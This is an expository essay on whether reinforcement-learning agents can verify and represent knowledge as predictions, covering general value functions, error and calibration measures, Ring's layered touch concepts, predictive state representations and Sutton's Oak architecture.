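Sutton wants an AI to verify the knowledge it has been given as well as the knowledge it has gained. Suppose the office manager tells the robot that a parcel belongs in the corner office and that the building opened in 1974. The robot can check the address by delivering the parcel, but it can't check the opening date by driving.

On a strict reading of the principle, the robot can store the date but can't maintain it, so somebody else has to. This may be acceptable, and most people can't check most of history either. On a looser reading, looking something up also counts as verification. The robot can test the action-contingent prediction "If I consult the building's records, I will read 1974." But the test will succeed even if the recorded date is wrong, so the robot still depends on people to keep the records right. A third option is for the robot to track how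 often each informant is right about things it can check, and to trust them accordingly about things it can't. This is probably the best way to handle testimony under the principle, though a manager who is always right about parcels may be unreliable about dates.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton discusses a pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris. Nobody tells the pupil which muscles to move to say "Paris", so the pupil has to work that out alone. The example shows how much instruction leaves out, but it doesn't explain how the pupil could check that the answer is Paris.

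In the same conversation, Sutton restates the principle for 2026 by asking what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He says that people made sure a large language model's knowledge was correct during post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text, and then froze it. His co-founder Khurram Javed similarly complains that engineers correct a simulator they have written only when they notice a fault, whereas an agent could keep correcting a model it has learned from its own experience. Javed does mention that some models are not frozen. For example, the makers of the code editor Cursor update the weights of its code-completion model from batches of user data.

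In the 2026 version, Sutton also wants a mind that stays coherent while it changes, "settling back into a good place" instead of drifting, a requirement missing from the 2001 version. Coherence is worth having, but it can't replace checking predictions against outcomes, because predictions can agree with each other and all be wrong. Sutton expects this checking never to end. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always be severe, and that the agent will have to keep adjusting them to whichever part of the world it is in.

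### Measures of error a robot can compute

The simplest check is to wait and compare the prediction with what happens. After making a prediction, the robot records the next readings of the cumulant, discounts them and adds them up. If it estimated 0.77 from three steps away and then hit the wall on the third step, the observed return is 0.81 and the error is 0.04. The closer the discount is to 1, the longer the robot has to record. With a discount of 0.9, the readings after the first 44 steps carry about 1% of the total weight, but with 0.99 it takes about 460 steps for the remaining weight to fall to 1%. A single drive proves little, so the robot has to average its errors over many drives.

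The average depends on which drives go into it. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2022) points out that return error covers only the states the agent happened to record, so only errors in those states count. Return error also fails for off-policy predictions, because the recorded readings come from the behaviour policy instead of the target policy. The test drives in the 2012 robot experiments avoided this problem, but relying on such drives limits how many policies one can check.

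RUPEE (recent unsigned projected error estimate) measures learning progress without test drives. It comes from Adam White's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge*, which used it to follow thousands of predictions about hundreds of policies. At each step the robot takes the TD error, which is the gap between its old estimate and the better one available a step later, and multiplies it by the eligibility trace. It keeps a running average of the result for each feature, and combines these averages with the second set of weights that gradient-based learning maintains anyway. RUPEE falls towards zero when the positive and negative errors associated with a feature cancel out. If the errors mostly have the same sign, RUPEE stays high, which means the robot can still learn something from them.

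RUPEE therefore measures how far the robot is from the best it can do with its present features, but not how good that best is. For example, a robot whose only feature is always on might have to predict whether the bumper will read 1 on the next step, which happens half the time. Its estimate settles around 0.5, and its errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. RUPEE is then about zero, even though the robot predicts the same thing in front of a wall as in an empty hall.

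Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, suggest that an agent should use further GVFs to predict how far it can trust the ones it has. One counts visits to a situation, another predicts the size of the error, and a pair of them gives the variance, or how widely the outcomes spread. In their example, a robot in a three-by-three grid predicts the colour of the wall in each direction. The robot mostly moves up and left, and the colour of the upper wall keeps changing. In the top left corner it has tried both walls many times, so it would trust both predictions if it relied only on visit counts. The error measure shows that it should trust only the leftward one. *Introspective Agents* is a position paper and does not test whether such an agent makes better decisions.

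Variance measures how much outcomes vary, not how accurate a prediction is. A correct 5% forecast has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, and a correct 50% forecast has a variance of 0.25, though both are equally accurate. If a door is always locked, the outcome of trying to get through it has no variance, even if the robot wrongly expects to succeed. The robot also has to learn these measures, and if it learns them from the same features as the original prediction, they will miss the same distinctions.

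A fourth measure is for detecting surprise. It has the odd name "unexpected demon error", after the demons of Horde, and Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, define it as

> | recent average error | ÷ (standard deviation of the error + a tiny constant)

where the constant prevents division by zero. Suppose that the robot's errors about getting through d1 usually average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.05. Then someone pushes a bookcase in front of the door, and the next few errors average 0.3. If the standard deviation has hardly moved yet, the score jumps to 1.5. This makes the measure useful for detecting faults. But it responds to a change in how well a prediction fits, so a prediction that has always been bad in the same way can score close to zero. The robot that always predicts 0.5 would again pass.

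Linke and colleagues studied how an agent should use such measures to choose which prediction to work on next. Their simplest test has two noisy targets whose averages stay fixed, one target that drifts slowly, and one that is constant. An agent that seeks out large errors may keep sampling the noisy targets long after it has learned their averages. The agents did better when each learner adjusted its own step size with a method called Autostep, which lowers the step size when the errors keep changing sign, which suggests noise, and keeps it high when they mostly have the same sign, which suggests there is more to learn. Linke and colleagues compared 14 ways of rewarding the agent and found that rewarding it for how much its weights changed was reliable if the learners adapted in this way. These experiments used a problem with only one state, which is much simpler than what a robot in a hall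 faces.

### Low error from a useless prediction

Even when error is measured accurately, the learner with the lower error can make the less useful predictions. Suppose the robot spends 50 of every 100 steps resting against a wall, in one stretch, and has to predict the next reading of its bumper, which is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. One learner repeats the current reading. It is wrong by 1 on two steps, when contact begins and when it ends, and right on the other 98. A second learner anticipates each change, but its numbers are imprecise. It predicts 0.8 before each step of contact and 0.2 before every other step, so it is off by 0.2 on all 100. The total error is 2 for the first learner and 20 for the second, or 2 and 4 if we square the errors. The first learner has the lower error either way, but it is useless for avoiding the wall, because it predicts contact only after contact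 has begun.

Kearney and colleagues call such an estimate tracking rather than prediction, and they construct a similar case with a signal that switches on and off. They also test what happens when other predictions depend on such an estimate. Their agent lived in a 30-by-30-block pen in the game Minecraft. At each step it received 100 pixels sampled from its view and a signal for whether it was touching anything. It had to learn three predictions, adapted from Ring's thought experiment. "Touch" predicts whether the agent would feel a surface if it reached out. "Touch-left" and "touch-right" predict what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right.

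The experiment compared two versions of the agent. In one, the touch prediction had a rich set of features. In the other, it had a single feature that was always on, so it could do little more than rise while the agent was touching something and fall afterwards. The touch-left and touch-right predictions had adequate features in both versions. In 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the single-feature touch prediction accumulated less error, as measured by RUPEE, than the one with rich features.

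The damage appeared in the predictions built on top. Kearney and colleagues averaged 150 cases of the agent approaching a wall and then turning left. In the version with the tracking estimate, touch-right predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned to put one there, and touch-left kept predicting a wall on the left as the agent turned away from it. The version with the good touch prediction stayed much closer to the truth. RUPEE was only slightly higher for the worse predictions. The researchers could see what had gone wrong because the pen is simple enough for them to know the right answers, which a designer usually won't.

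The experiment deliberately used a single feature that obviously couldn't work, so it doesn't show how often tracking occurs in practice. It does show that a learner can score better on a standard measure while everything that relies on its predictions fails. An agent that used RUPEE to choose which predictions to keep would have kept the wrong one.

### Looking at the features a prediction relies on

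Kearney and colleagues propose checking a prediction by examining the learner's weights and step sizes. They give every weight its own step size, and extend Autostep to adjust these step sizes during off-policy learning. When a feature has a large weight and a small step size, the prediction relies on that feature and the learner has stopped revising its weight. They therefore divide the size of each weight by its step size and average the results over the features.

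The step sizes alone distinguished the good touch-left and touch-right predictions from the ruined ones. They shrank as the agent learned the good predictions but stayed at about 0.25 throughout for the ruined ones. However, the step sizes didn't separate the two touch predictions late in learning. Dividing the weights by the step sizes did, because the weight of the lone feature remained small.

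This is promising, but the evidence comes from only one pen and one deliberately crippled learner. Weights also grow with the units of the signal, so the score can be used to compare two answers to the same question but not answers to different questions. Signals that are very easy to predict may be another problem. In Linke and colleagues' experiment, Autostep left the step size high for the constant target, because once the error reached zero there was nothing left to adjust. If the extended method does the same, a perfect prediction could get an unimpressive score. A prediction can also rely on sensible features and still be useless to the agent. Finding out whether it is useful still requires trying it, for example by comparing how well the robot delivers parcels with and without the prediction.

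### Does reliability amount to knowledge?

A lucky guess can be true, so philosophers have long asked what else a true belief needs to count as knowledge, and a traditional answer is justification. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This account would suit predictions well, since a prediction would be true if it matched the observed return and justified if that learner's predictions usually did.

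*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* argues against this with an example Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A man drives through a district full of barn facades, which look like barns from the road but have nothing behind them. By chance he looks at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers would say he doesn't know it is a barn. His way of recognising barns is reliable if we count across the whole country, but not if we count only this district.

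Kearney and Pilarski apply this to GVFs. A prediction has a clear accuracy over any given set of states, but nothing in the world makes one set the right one, and a robot can't check every possible state. They conclude that accuracy is important evidence but can't fully justify a prediction. Their experiment compares two predictions of a robot arm's elbow angle, both looking about 2.5 seconds ahead, with the same settings but different features. The one that merely tracked the angle had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

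A reliabilist can reply that the right set of states depends on what the prediction is for. If the robot uses its bump forecast to brake, the moments that matter are those just before contact, and a tracking estimate is wrong at every one of them. Average error hides this because most moments are uneventful. Goldman similarly held that knowing requires the ability to distinguish the actual situation from the relevant alternatives, and a tracking estimate can't be used to distinguish an approaching wall from an empty hall. The experiments would then count against average error as a measure of reliability, but not against reliabilism.

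I think this reply succeeds for the tracking estimate, but it comes at a price for the predictive programme.

An engineer can decide what a bump forecast is for, but an agent that chose its own predictions would need to know the purpose of each one before it could tell which were reliable.

### Calibration

For predictions that are probabilities, there is a further check. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the frequencies, so that the robot bumps on 80% of the drives for which it predicted an 80% chance of a bump. Suppose it makes 1,000 drives and bumps on 200 of them. Here are three ways it could have forecast them:

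| Forecast | Bumps | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every drive | 200 of 1,000 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 5% on 800 drives, 80% on the other 200 | 40 of 800, 160 of 200 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 0% on the same 800 drives, 100% on the same 200 | 40 of 800, 160 of 200 | No | 0.08 |

The robot that always predicts 20% is perfectly calibrated, but it has learned only the base rate, which is how often bumps happen overall, so it can't help anyone decide which drives to avoid. The robot in the last row is badly overconfident, but it would be more useful because it separates safe drives from risky ones.

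The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a bump as 1 and no bump as 0, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If you believe the chance of a bump is 80%, forecasting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while forecasting 100% gives 0.20.

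Calibration also depends on which cases we count. Suppose a robot forecasts a 5% chance of a bump on some of its drives, and across the whole building it does bump on 5% of them. In a new wing with glass doors, it might bump on half of the drives with that same forecast.

A GVF gives an expectation, which need not be a probability. Suppose the robot predicts how many seconds it will wait at the office door. Half the time the door opens at once, and half the time it takes a minute, so the correct expectation is 30 seconds, although the robot never waits 30 seconds. We can check the prediction by taking the occasions when the robot predicted about 30 seconds and comparing the average wait with 30. But if the parcel is due in 45 seconds, the robot can't tell from the expectation that it has a 50% chance of being late. The variance would show that the waits are spread out, but not that they are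 always either zero or a minute. To predict the chance of being late, the robot needs another GVF, with a cumulant of 1 if the deadline passes while the door is still shut. Even then, an estimate that is a sum of weights can be −0.02 or 1.1, neither of which is a valid probability.

### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can write "90% sure" beside an answer, which anyone can read. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored them with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% scores 0.30, while stating 50% every time guarantees 0.25. The Brier score also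 rewards accuracy, so ranking models by it does not rank them on calibration alone. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores about 0.05, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21, though both are calibrated.

Smaller models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. That percentage is almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. The same paper notes that a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible outputs does substantially better. It also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals inside a model for calibration and for stated confidence lie at right angles to each other.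 So a model may contain usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The paper argues for a different kind of model and reports no experiment of its own on this point. Its explanation fits the small models well but is probably too broad. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 result that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, although it is still too high when the models are simply asked for it.

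Developers can also improve calibration with temperature scaling, which uses questions with known answers to make a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Someone must first check those answers, and the adjustment may not work for other kinds of questions. The delivery robot gets its corrections more easily, since every drive towards the doorway ends with or without a bump. When a language model gives a 90% probability that a building opened in 1974, it usually receives no outcome to compare with that estimate.

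## Building abstract concepts out of predictions

Every drive helps the delivery robot correct its forecast about bumps, but it has no sensor that detects doorways. To represent what it knows about doorways as predictions, it has to start with predictions about things it does sense, such as bumps and carpet, and then make predictions about those predictions.

### One prediction inside another

Ring describes three ways to build on an existing prediction. The simplest is to use it as an input, so that the robot computes its other estimates from its current bump forecast as well as from the camera pixels. The robot can also use a prediction as a target. "If I turn left, what will my bump forecast be?" is a GVF whose cumulant is an existing forecast instead of a sensor reading. Finally, the robot can use a prediction as a goal, by learning a policy that leads to where the prediction is high.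 For example, a home robot might predict whether trying to recharge on the spot would succeed. That prediction is high only near the charger, so the robot can learn to go there. It can then predict how many steps the trip will take, and so use the charger as a landmark without having a symbol for it.

Predictions should not use each other as targets in a circle, because their estimates can grow without limit. *General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two predictions that each use the other as their cumulant. Suppose the discount is 0.95 and both estimates start at 1 in every state. Each new estimate is the other's value plus 0.95 times its own, which makes 1.95. The next two rounds give 3.80 and 7.41. A designer should therefore avoid defining a room as a space with a doorway and a doorway as a gap between rooms. At least one of the two definitions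 has to trace back to sensor readings without going through the other.

### From a fingertip to a floor plan

In Ring's thought experiment, a round robot lives in a flat world of houses, rooms and pillars. It can roll forward or backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, and stick out a finger with a touch sensor at the tip. It also has a camera with a narrow view, but the pixels arrive in shuffled order, so the robot starts with no idea that they form an image. All its predictions are ultimately about touch:

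| Layer | What the robot predicts, or works out from its predictions | Rough everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The touch reading if it extends its finger | Something in reach |
| 2 | The layer 1 prediction after one turn left or right | Something in reach to the side |
| 3 | The same for twelve directions, like the numbers on a clock | A map of what is in reach |
| 4 | Whether it can turn until it faces something it can touch | Being next to something |
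| 5 | How many steps it can roll before that becomes likely | Distance ahead |
| 6 | The same distance in all twelve directions | A map of obstacles |
| 7 | How long it can roll with something close at its side | Being beside a wall |
| 8 | How many steps it needs to get beside a wall | Distance to a wall |
| 9 | How far it must roll to a wall in each direction | A map of walls |
| 10 | Combinations of the layer 9 distances | Room, hallway, size of a room |
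| 11 | Something close on both sides and a room just ahead | Being in a doorway |
| 12 | How to get from each room to the others | A floor plan |

The robot can check the second layer's predictions by turning left and extending its finger. In the third layer, the predictions start to work as a memory. If the robot faces a wall and turns right, the wall must now be one position to its left, so the robot can update its map even when the camera no longer shows the wall. The map of obstacles also works as a memory, so if a pillar disappears while the robot is facing away, the map still includes it until the robot turns round and looks.

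The fourth layer introduces a behaviour with no fixed length, because the nearest thing to touch may be one turn away or six. Ring gives this behaviour a 10% chance of stopping after each step that doesn't bring the robot face to face with something. For a wall directly behind the robot, six turns away, the prediction is therefore 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, even if the robot is certain the wall is there. Like the 0.81 in the earlier wall example, this number reflects both distance and likelihood.

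The seventh layer separates walls from pillars. The robot can touch either, but only a wall allows it to roll along for many steps with something close at its side. The doorway in the eleventh layer is then a place where the robot could turn left or right and soon touch something, or roll forward and soon be in a room.

This is the concept of being *in* a doorway. To represent "there is a doorway ahead", the robot must also predict how many steps it has to roll before the doorway condition holds. That prediction belongs to the twelfth layer, which Ring only sketches. He suggests that "kitchen" could stand for a group of expectations about nearby walls and doorways, and "living room" for the places from which the robot can reach the kitchen through a doorway. He admits that his doorway only partly matches the ordinary notion. A gap between two filing cabinets could pass the test, and a closed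 door would fail it because it feels like a wall to a fingertip.

Ring chose by hand all 47 predictions, 13 behaviours built on the five basic actions, 13 combinations such as "room", and the thresholds for what counts as near. He also assumed a perfect learning method and as much experience as each layer needs, and he never ran the system. He asks whether choosing the touch sensor in advance is cheating, since the agent can't tell one signal from another, and answers that a designer may use outside knowledge to show what is possible.

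That is fair for a claim about what predictions can represent. The thought experiment makes a good case that one can define something close to a doorway in terms of touch alone. But to write the seventh layer, Ring had to know already what a wall is and why the concept would be useful. The Minecraft experiment in the previous section did train versions of the lowest predictions, and a poor touch prediction ruined the ones above it.

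### Objects that are still there when the robot looks away

In *Investigating Experience*, Koop (2008) responds to the complaint that a representation tied to concrete experience can't capture abstract knowledge. Her case study is the concept of an object, such as a parcel, which can move or disappear while a doorway stays where it is. Her framework uses predictions and options (ways of behaving that have a stopping rule). The agent doesn't have to learn everything in the framework from experience, but it must be able to check all of it against experience. The case study covers existence, persistence and permanence, and then patterns of experience.

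The delivery robot could represent the existence of a parcel on a desk as a group of predictions, such as that it will see brown if it looks that way and meet resistance if it pushes there. The parcel persists if these predictions continue to hold over time. Permanence also requires the robot to predict, while facing the other way, that it would see the parcel again if it turned back. If someone has taken the parcel, the robot will find that this prediction was wrong when it turns.

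Koop claims only that some of what we mean by objects can be expressed in terms of experience, and her evidence, like Ring's, is a series of examples. In 1991, Gary Drescher described a simulated agent that, according to Ring, built a rudimentary understanding of object permanence on its own from primitive senses and actions. Ring thinks the agent created a few clear levels of abstraction, but doubts that its mechanism was general enough to create many more.

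### Predictions instead of hidden states

Much of what matters to a robot is hidden from its sensors, such as whether a door is locked. The usual solution is to list the possible states of the world and keep a probability for each. A predictive state representation instead keeps predictions for certain tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push, and the door opens", and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the robot takes those actions.

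Suppose that the office door is either locked or unlocked and stays that way. A push never opens it when it is locked. When it is unlocked, a push opens it nine times out of ten, because it sometimes sticks, and afterwards it swings shut again. The usual model has two hidden states. The predictive version has two tests instead:

> g = the chance that a push would open the door
>
> h = the chance that a push would fail

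If the door is as likely to be locked as not, g is 0.45 and h is 0.55. The robot can compute the chance of any longer test by multiplying these two numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. For example:

> chance of failing and then opening = 0.1 × g
>
> chance of failing twice = h − 0.1 × g

Now the robot pushes and the door doesn't open. The new value of g is the chance of failing and then opening, divided by the chance of failing, or 0.045 / 0.55, which is about 0.08. In the model with hidden states, the chance that the door is unlocked falls from 50% to about 9%, and nine tenths of that is about 8%. The robot gets the same correct answer without any variable that stands for "locked".

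A representation like this is linear because the prediction for every test is a weighted sum of the predictions for a few core tests. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a linear predictive state representation can describe any system that a model with a finite number of hidden states can, using no more core tests than the smallest such model has states. The door needs two hidden states in the first kind of model and two core tests in the second.

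So in principle, an agent can replace hidden states with predictions without losing anything, and it needs no more predictions than there were hidden states. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the core tests, and there may still be a great many of them. A building with ten such doors has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of locked and unlocked, so the theorem guarantees only that 1,024 tests are enough. Schlegel and colleagues say the complex training methods for these representations do not work well in practice, although they cite extensions that compete with the best methods for modelling dynamical systems. They also doubt that an agent in a large world should look for a state it can use to answer every possible question, and suggest that it look for one that helps with its own goals.

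Tests are closely related to GVFs. The test "push, and the door opens" is a GVF with a discount of 0 and a cumulant of 1 if the door opens. A longer test adds a second GVF that predicts the value of the first. Ring's second layer predicts his first in this way, and he says that his first three layers differ little from a predictive state representation. The fourth layer does differ, because it includes behaviors like "turn until you face something", which, unlike a test, has no fixed number of steps.

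### What networks of predictions gained

Most systems that need a memory use a recurrent neural network. It keeps a list of numbers and, at every step, computes a new list from the old one and the latest observation. The numbers can come to represent anything that improves the network's output, which makes the network flexible. It is also hard to train, because if something the agent saw twenty steps ago matters now, the training method has to trace the error back through twenty updates. To save computation, engineers usually stop tracing after a set number of steps.

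Schlegel and colleagues require every number in the list to be a GVF's prediction. Each number then has its own training target one step later, so there is less need to trace errors back. They tested this in Compass World, a simulated world with walls of five colours. The agent sees a colour only when it is right in front of a wall, and otherwise sees white. It must predict which wall it would reach if it kept going forward, which it can't tell from the current observation.

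With 40 GVFs as its memory, the network predicted almost perfectly even when the training method traced errors back only one step. It learned noticeably faster than the ordinary recurrent networks when the limit was four steps, but the difference disappeared with longer limits. To give some of the ordinary networks the same prior knowledge, the team had them learn the same predictions as extra tasks. This helped somewhat, but much less than building the memory out of predictions.

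Schlegel and colleagues also compared the networks at forecasting two artificial time series twelve steps ahead. The first was a sum of four sine waves, and the predictive network forecast it better at every limit. The second came from an equation with a time delay. The predictive network did better on it when the limit was short, but with a limit of eight steps or more, an ordinary recurrent network learned faster and forecast better. The predictive network's main advantage was therefore ease of training, which seems to have come with some loss of accuracy on the second series. The researchers suggest that their choice of GVFs suited that series less well.

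### Options and their models

A robot that plans each motor command separately can't plan far ahead. At ten commands a second, a one-minute delivery requires 600 choices. An option, such as "go through the door", lets the robot treat a long stretch of behaviour as a single choice. It consists of a policy and a stopping rule, and in Ring's version also a list of the states where it can start. The option's model predicts how much reward the robot will collect before the option stops, and what state the robot will be in then. These predictions are GVFs too. One predicts the reward, with the reward at each step as its cumulant, and the others each predict one feature of the end state.

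Suppose that a delivery is worth 100 points, minus one for every second it takes, and that the robot has learned three options:

- "Go through the door" takes 10 seconds. It works 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot finds the door locked and is still in the hall.
- "Take the side corridor" takes 40 seconds and always gets the robot into the office.
- "Go to the desk" takes 20 seconds from inside the office.

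Being in the office is therefore worth 100 − 20 = 80 points, and taking the corridor is worth 80 − 40 = 40. Trying the door first is worth −10 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 62 points, where the last term covers the times when the robot has to turn back and use the corridor. So it should try the door. By the same calculation, the door is worth trying whenever the chance of getting through is above 25%. The robot has planned more than a minute of behaviour using three models, none of which includes motor commands.

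The model of "go through the door" contains much of what Connects(d1, hall, office) states, and adds how long going through takes and how often it works. A later section discusses methods that derive readable symbols from options. If the model predicts only the average of each feature, it can describe an impossible state. For example, if the robot ends up in the office 80% of the time and in the hall 20% of the time, its average position may be inside the wall. This does no harm if the robot's value estimate is a weighted sum of the features, because the value of the average then equals the average of the values. With other kinds of estimate, the robot could plan from a position it can never occupy.

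### The five steps of Oak

People chose the predictions and options in these examples. Sutton's Oak architecture (short for "options and knowledge") is a plan for an agent that would keep creating its own. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton, gives five steps, which for the delivery robot might go like this:

1. Make a feature. The robot combines its inputs into a new signal, which happens to be high when there is carpet underneath and something close on both sides.
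2. Pose a subproblem. It sets itself the task of reaching a state where this signal is high.
3. Learn an option. By trial and error, it finds a way of driving that gets it there, and learns when to stop.
4. Learn the option's model. It learns to predict how long the drive takes and where it ends.
5. Plan. It uses the model to choose routes, as in the example with the three options.

The cycle then repeats, with new features built on what the robot has already learned. According to Amii, every component is supposed to learn continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent tunes from experience.

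The second to fifth steps have worked in small simulated problems. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sutton, Machado and colleagues posed subproblems that keep the original reward and add a bonus for a chosen feature when the option stops. An option that ignored the reward might take the robot to the door by the shortest route, even across a wet floor. The researchers found that models of their options were much more likely to be useful in planning than models of several other kinds of options, including shortest paths to bottlenecks such as doorways. They also showed that an agent can learn the options and models online with standard methods. The Critterbot, a physical robot, provides evidence for part of the third step, since it learned eight policies in parallel that each raised a different sensor reading.

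The first step is the least developed. Deep networks learn features, but they tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new data, which is a serious problem for an agent meant to build on its earlier concepts for years. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. He was more cautious when he graded the parts of Oak in 2025. His grades ranged from apparently done, for the most complete parts, to many ideas but no specific proposal, for the least complete. Some of the work depended on deep networks that can learn continually.

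No published work seems to demonstrate the whole cycle running for many rounds, each building on the last. Sutton was still presenting Oak as a vision in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In July he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, a company built around these ideas, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. Oak Lab hopes eventually to build an agent that runs on 20 watts.

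Its first research post was about IDBD and NetworkIDBD, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's, adjusts each weight's step size during learning. NetworkIDBD, judging by its name, is probably a version for neural networks. The post therefore concerns Oak's step sizes, not the creation of options or plans. Koop had tested IDBD in 2008 on a simple prediction task. The agent found the best step size whether or not its observations tended to stay the same from one moment to the next, but tuning the step size mattered more when they did.

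### Choosing what to predict

A robot with 50 sensors, a few hundred policies and several time scales could make tens of thousands of different predictions, even without counting predictions about other predictions. Most of them would be useless. Ring leaves open how an agent should choose which ones to learn, and Oak has the same problem in its first two steps, because the agent must decide which features should get a subproblem.

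The choice of predictions has a large effect even in a small world. Schlegel and colleagues tried several other sets of GVFs in Compass World. In one set, the predictions didn't end when the agent reached a wall, so their values could climb to 100 while the agent stood in front of it. The network did clearly worse with this set. Another set consisted of the five questions the agent had to answer. These contain all the information it needs, but the agent learned them too slowly for them to serve as a memory. A set designed by experts gave a lower final error than the team's simple default, without a clear advantage in learning speed. So the predictions have to be useful once learned, and the agent has to be able to learn them early enough to use them.

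Schlegel and colleagues then let the agent search for useful GVFs. It started with 100 random ones and used them to answer the five questions about walls. After every million steps, it removed the GVFs with the smallest weights in its answers and replaced them with random new ones, built from a list of simple cumulants, discounts and policies. When it replaced 20% each time, its error fell almost to zero over 100 million steps, and it did nearly as well as with the hand-designed set. This is good evidence that an agent can find useful predictions by itself. However, people wrote the list, and the search was slow. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need about 116 days for 100 million steps.

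Another method gradually adjusts the questions to improve the agent's performance at its main task. The 2019 work on discovering useful questions did this for cumulants and discounts. Schlegel and colleagues judge it reasonably effective, though it takes a lot of computation and is sometimes hard to train. They also point out that all its questions were about what happens under the agent's current policy. It therefore couldn't have discovered "could I touch something if I turned left?", which is about a different way of behaving. Ring's construction depends on such questions from the second layer up.

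Layering predictions creates another problem for any method that keeps only useful ones. The search in Compass World discards a prediction that has little weight in the final answers, even if another prediction uses it as a cumulant. This rule might delete the touch prediction in Ring's robot, because the robot judges rooms by its distances from walls, not by touch. Replacing that prediction with a random one would then change the meaning of every layer above it. Schlegel and colleagues suggest also giving a prediction credit when other useful predictions depend on it.

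That would protect the lower layers only once the upper ones exist. A robot that needs ten layers to form the concept of a doorway must have another reason to keep the lower ones until then. Some of Ring's layers do provide one, since knowing the distance to an obstacle already helps a robot avoid collisions, and knowing that it is beside a wall helps it follow a hall. An agent that judges predictions by their usefulness can probably build such a concept one layer at a time. It will have much more trouble with a concept whose lower layers are useless until the top one exists.

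## Deciding what cannot be stated as a prediction

Ring's layers of predictions range from what a fingertip feels to the layout of a floor plan, but the robot can drive up to and touch everything on a floor plan. A delivery robot may also need to know that a courier came yesterday, or that the receptionist is annoyed. We can test whether a prediction can represent such knowledge by writing down the belief and the best prediction of the form "if I do this, I will observe that", then looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is one, the two differ in meaning, and a robot that stores only the prediction has not stored the belief, though the prediction may still be good evidence for it.

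### Six attempts at translation

| Kind of knowledge | Belief | Attempted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The present room | There is a doorway ahead | If I drive forward, the floor will change from tile to carpet before I bump into anything |
| The past | A courier left a parcel at the door yesterday | If I play yesterday's recording, I will see a parcel |
| A general law | Wheels always grip less on a wet floor | If I brake on a wet floor, I will slide further than on a dry one |
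| A theorem | No route covers these six corridors exactly once each | If I cover all six corridors, I will repeat one |
| Another mind | The receptionist is annoyed | If I ask her whether she is annoyed, she will say yes |
| A convention | Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands | If I look up the capital, I will read "Amsterdam" |

The translation works best for the doorway, because the robot can test the prediction now with its own sensors. One prediction isn't enough, since carpet can also begin in the middle of an open hall, but the robot can add others about bumps to either side and about what its camera will show. Each added prediction makes mismatches rarer. Lewis and Chisholm disagreed in the 1940s about whether mismatches could ever disappear.

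Nothing the robot does now can have yesterday as its outcome, so a prediction about the parcel has to be about a trace, such as a recording. If someone has wiped the recording, the prediction is false even though the belief is true. If someone has swapped in last week's recording, the prediction can be true even though the belief is false. More traces would help, such as a signature or the courier's memory, but even if they were all gone, it would still be true or false that a parcel was there. A defender of predictions might suggest "If I had been at the door at noon yesterday, I would have seen a parcel." This is much closer to the belief, but the robot can't go back and check it, so this version loses the main advantage that Sutton claimed for predictions.

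Single instances of a law translate well into predictions, and one learned forecast can cover wet floors the robot has never driven on. The word "always" is harder to translate. Suppose the robot brakes on wet floors 300 times and slides further than on dry ones every time. If there is one exception in a thousand, the chance of meeting none in 300 tries is still about 74%, so we can't tell from the record whether the law holds always or with rare exceptions. Symbols don't solve that problem, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than the speaker has observed, as Quine (1969) remarks in *Epistemology Naturalized*. But we can at least use symbols to state the law, which applies even to floors in buildings the robot will never enter. A forecast covers only what will happen to this robot. To include those other floors, the prediction would have to begin "for every wet floor",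 and "every" is a word from logic, which the next section covers.

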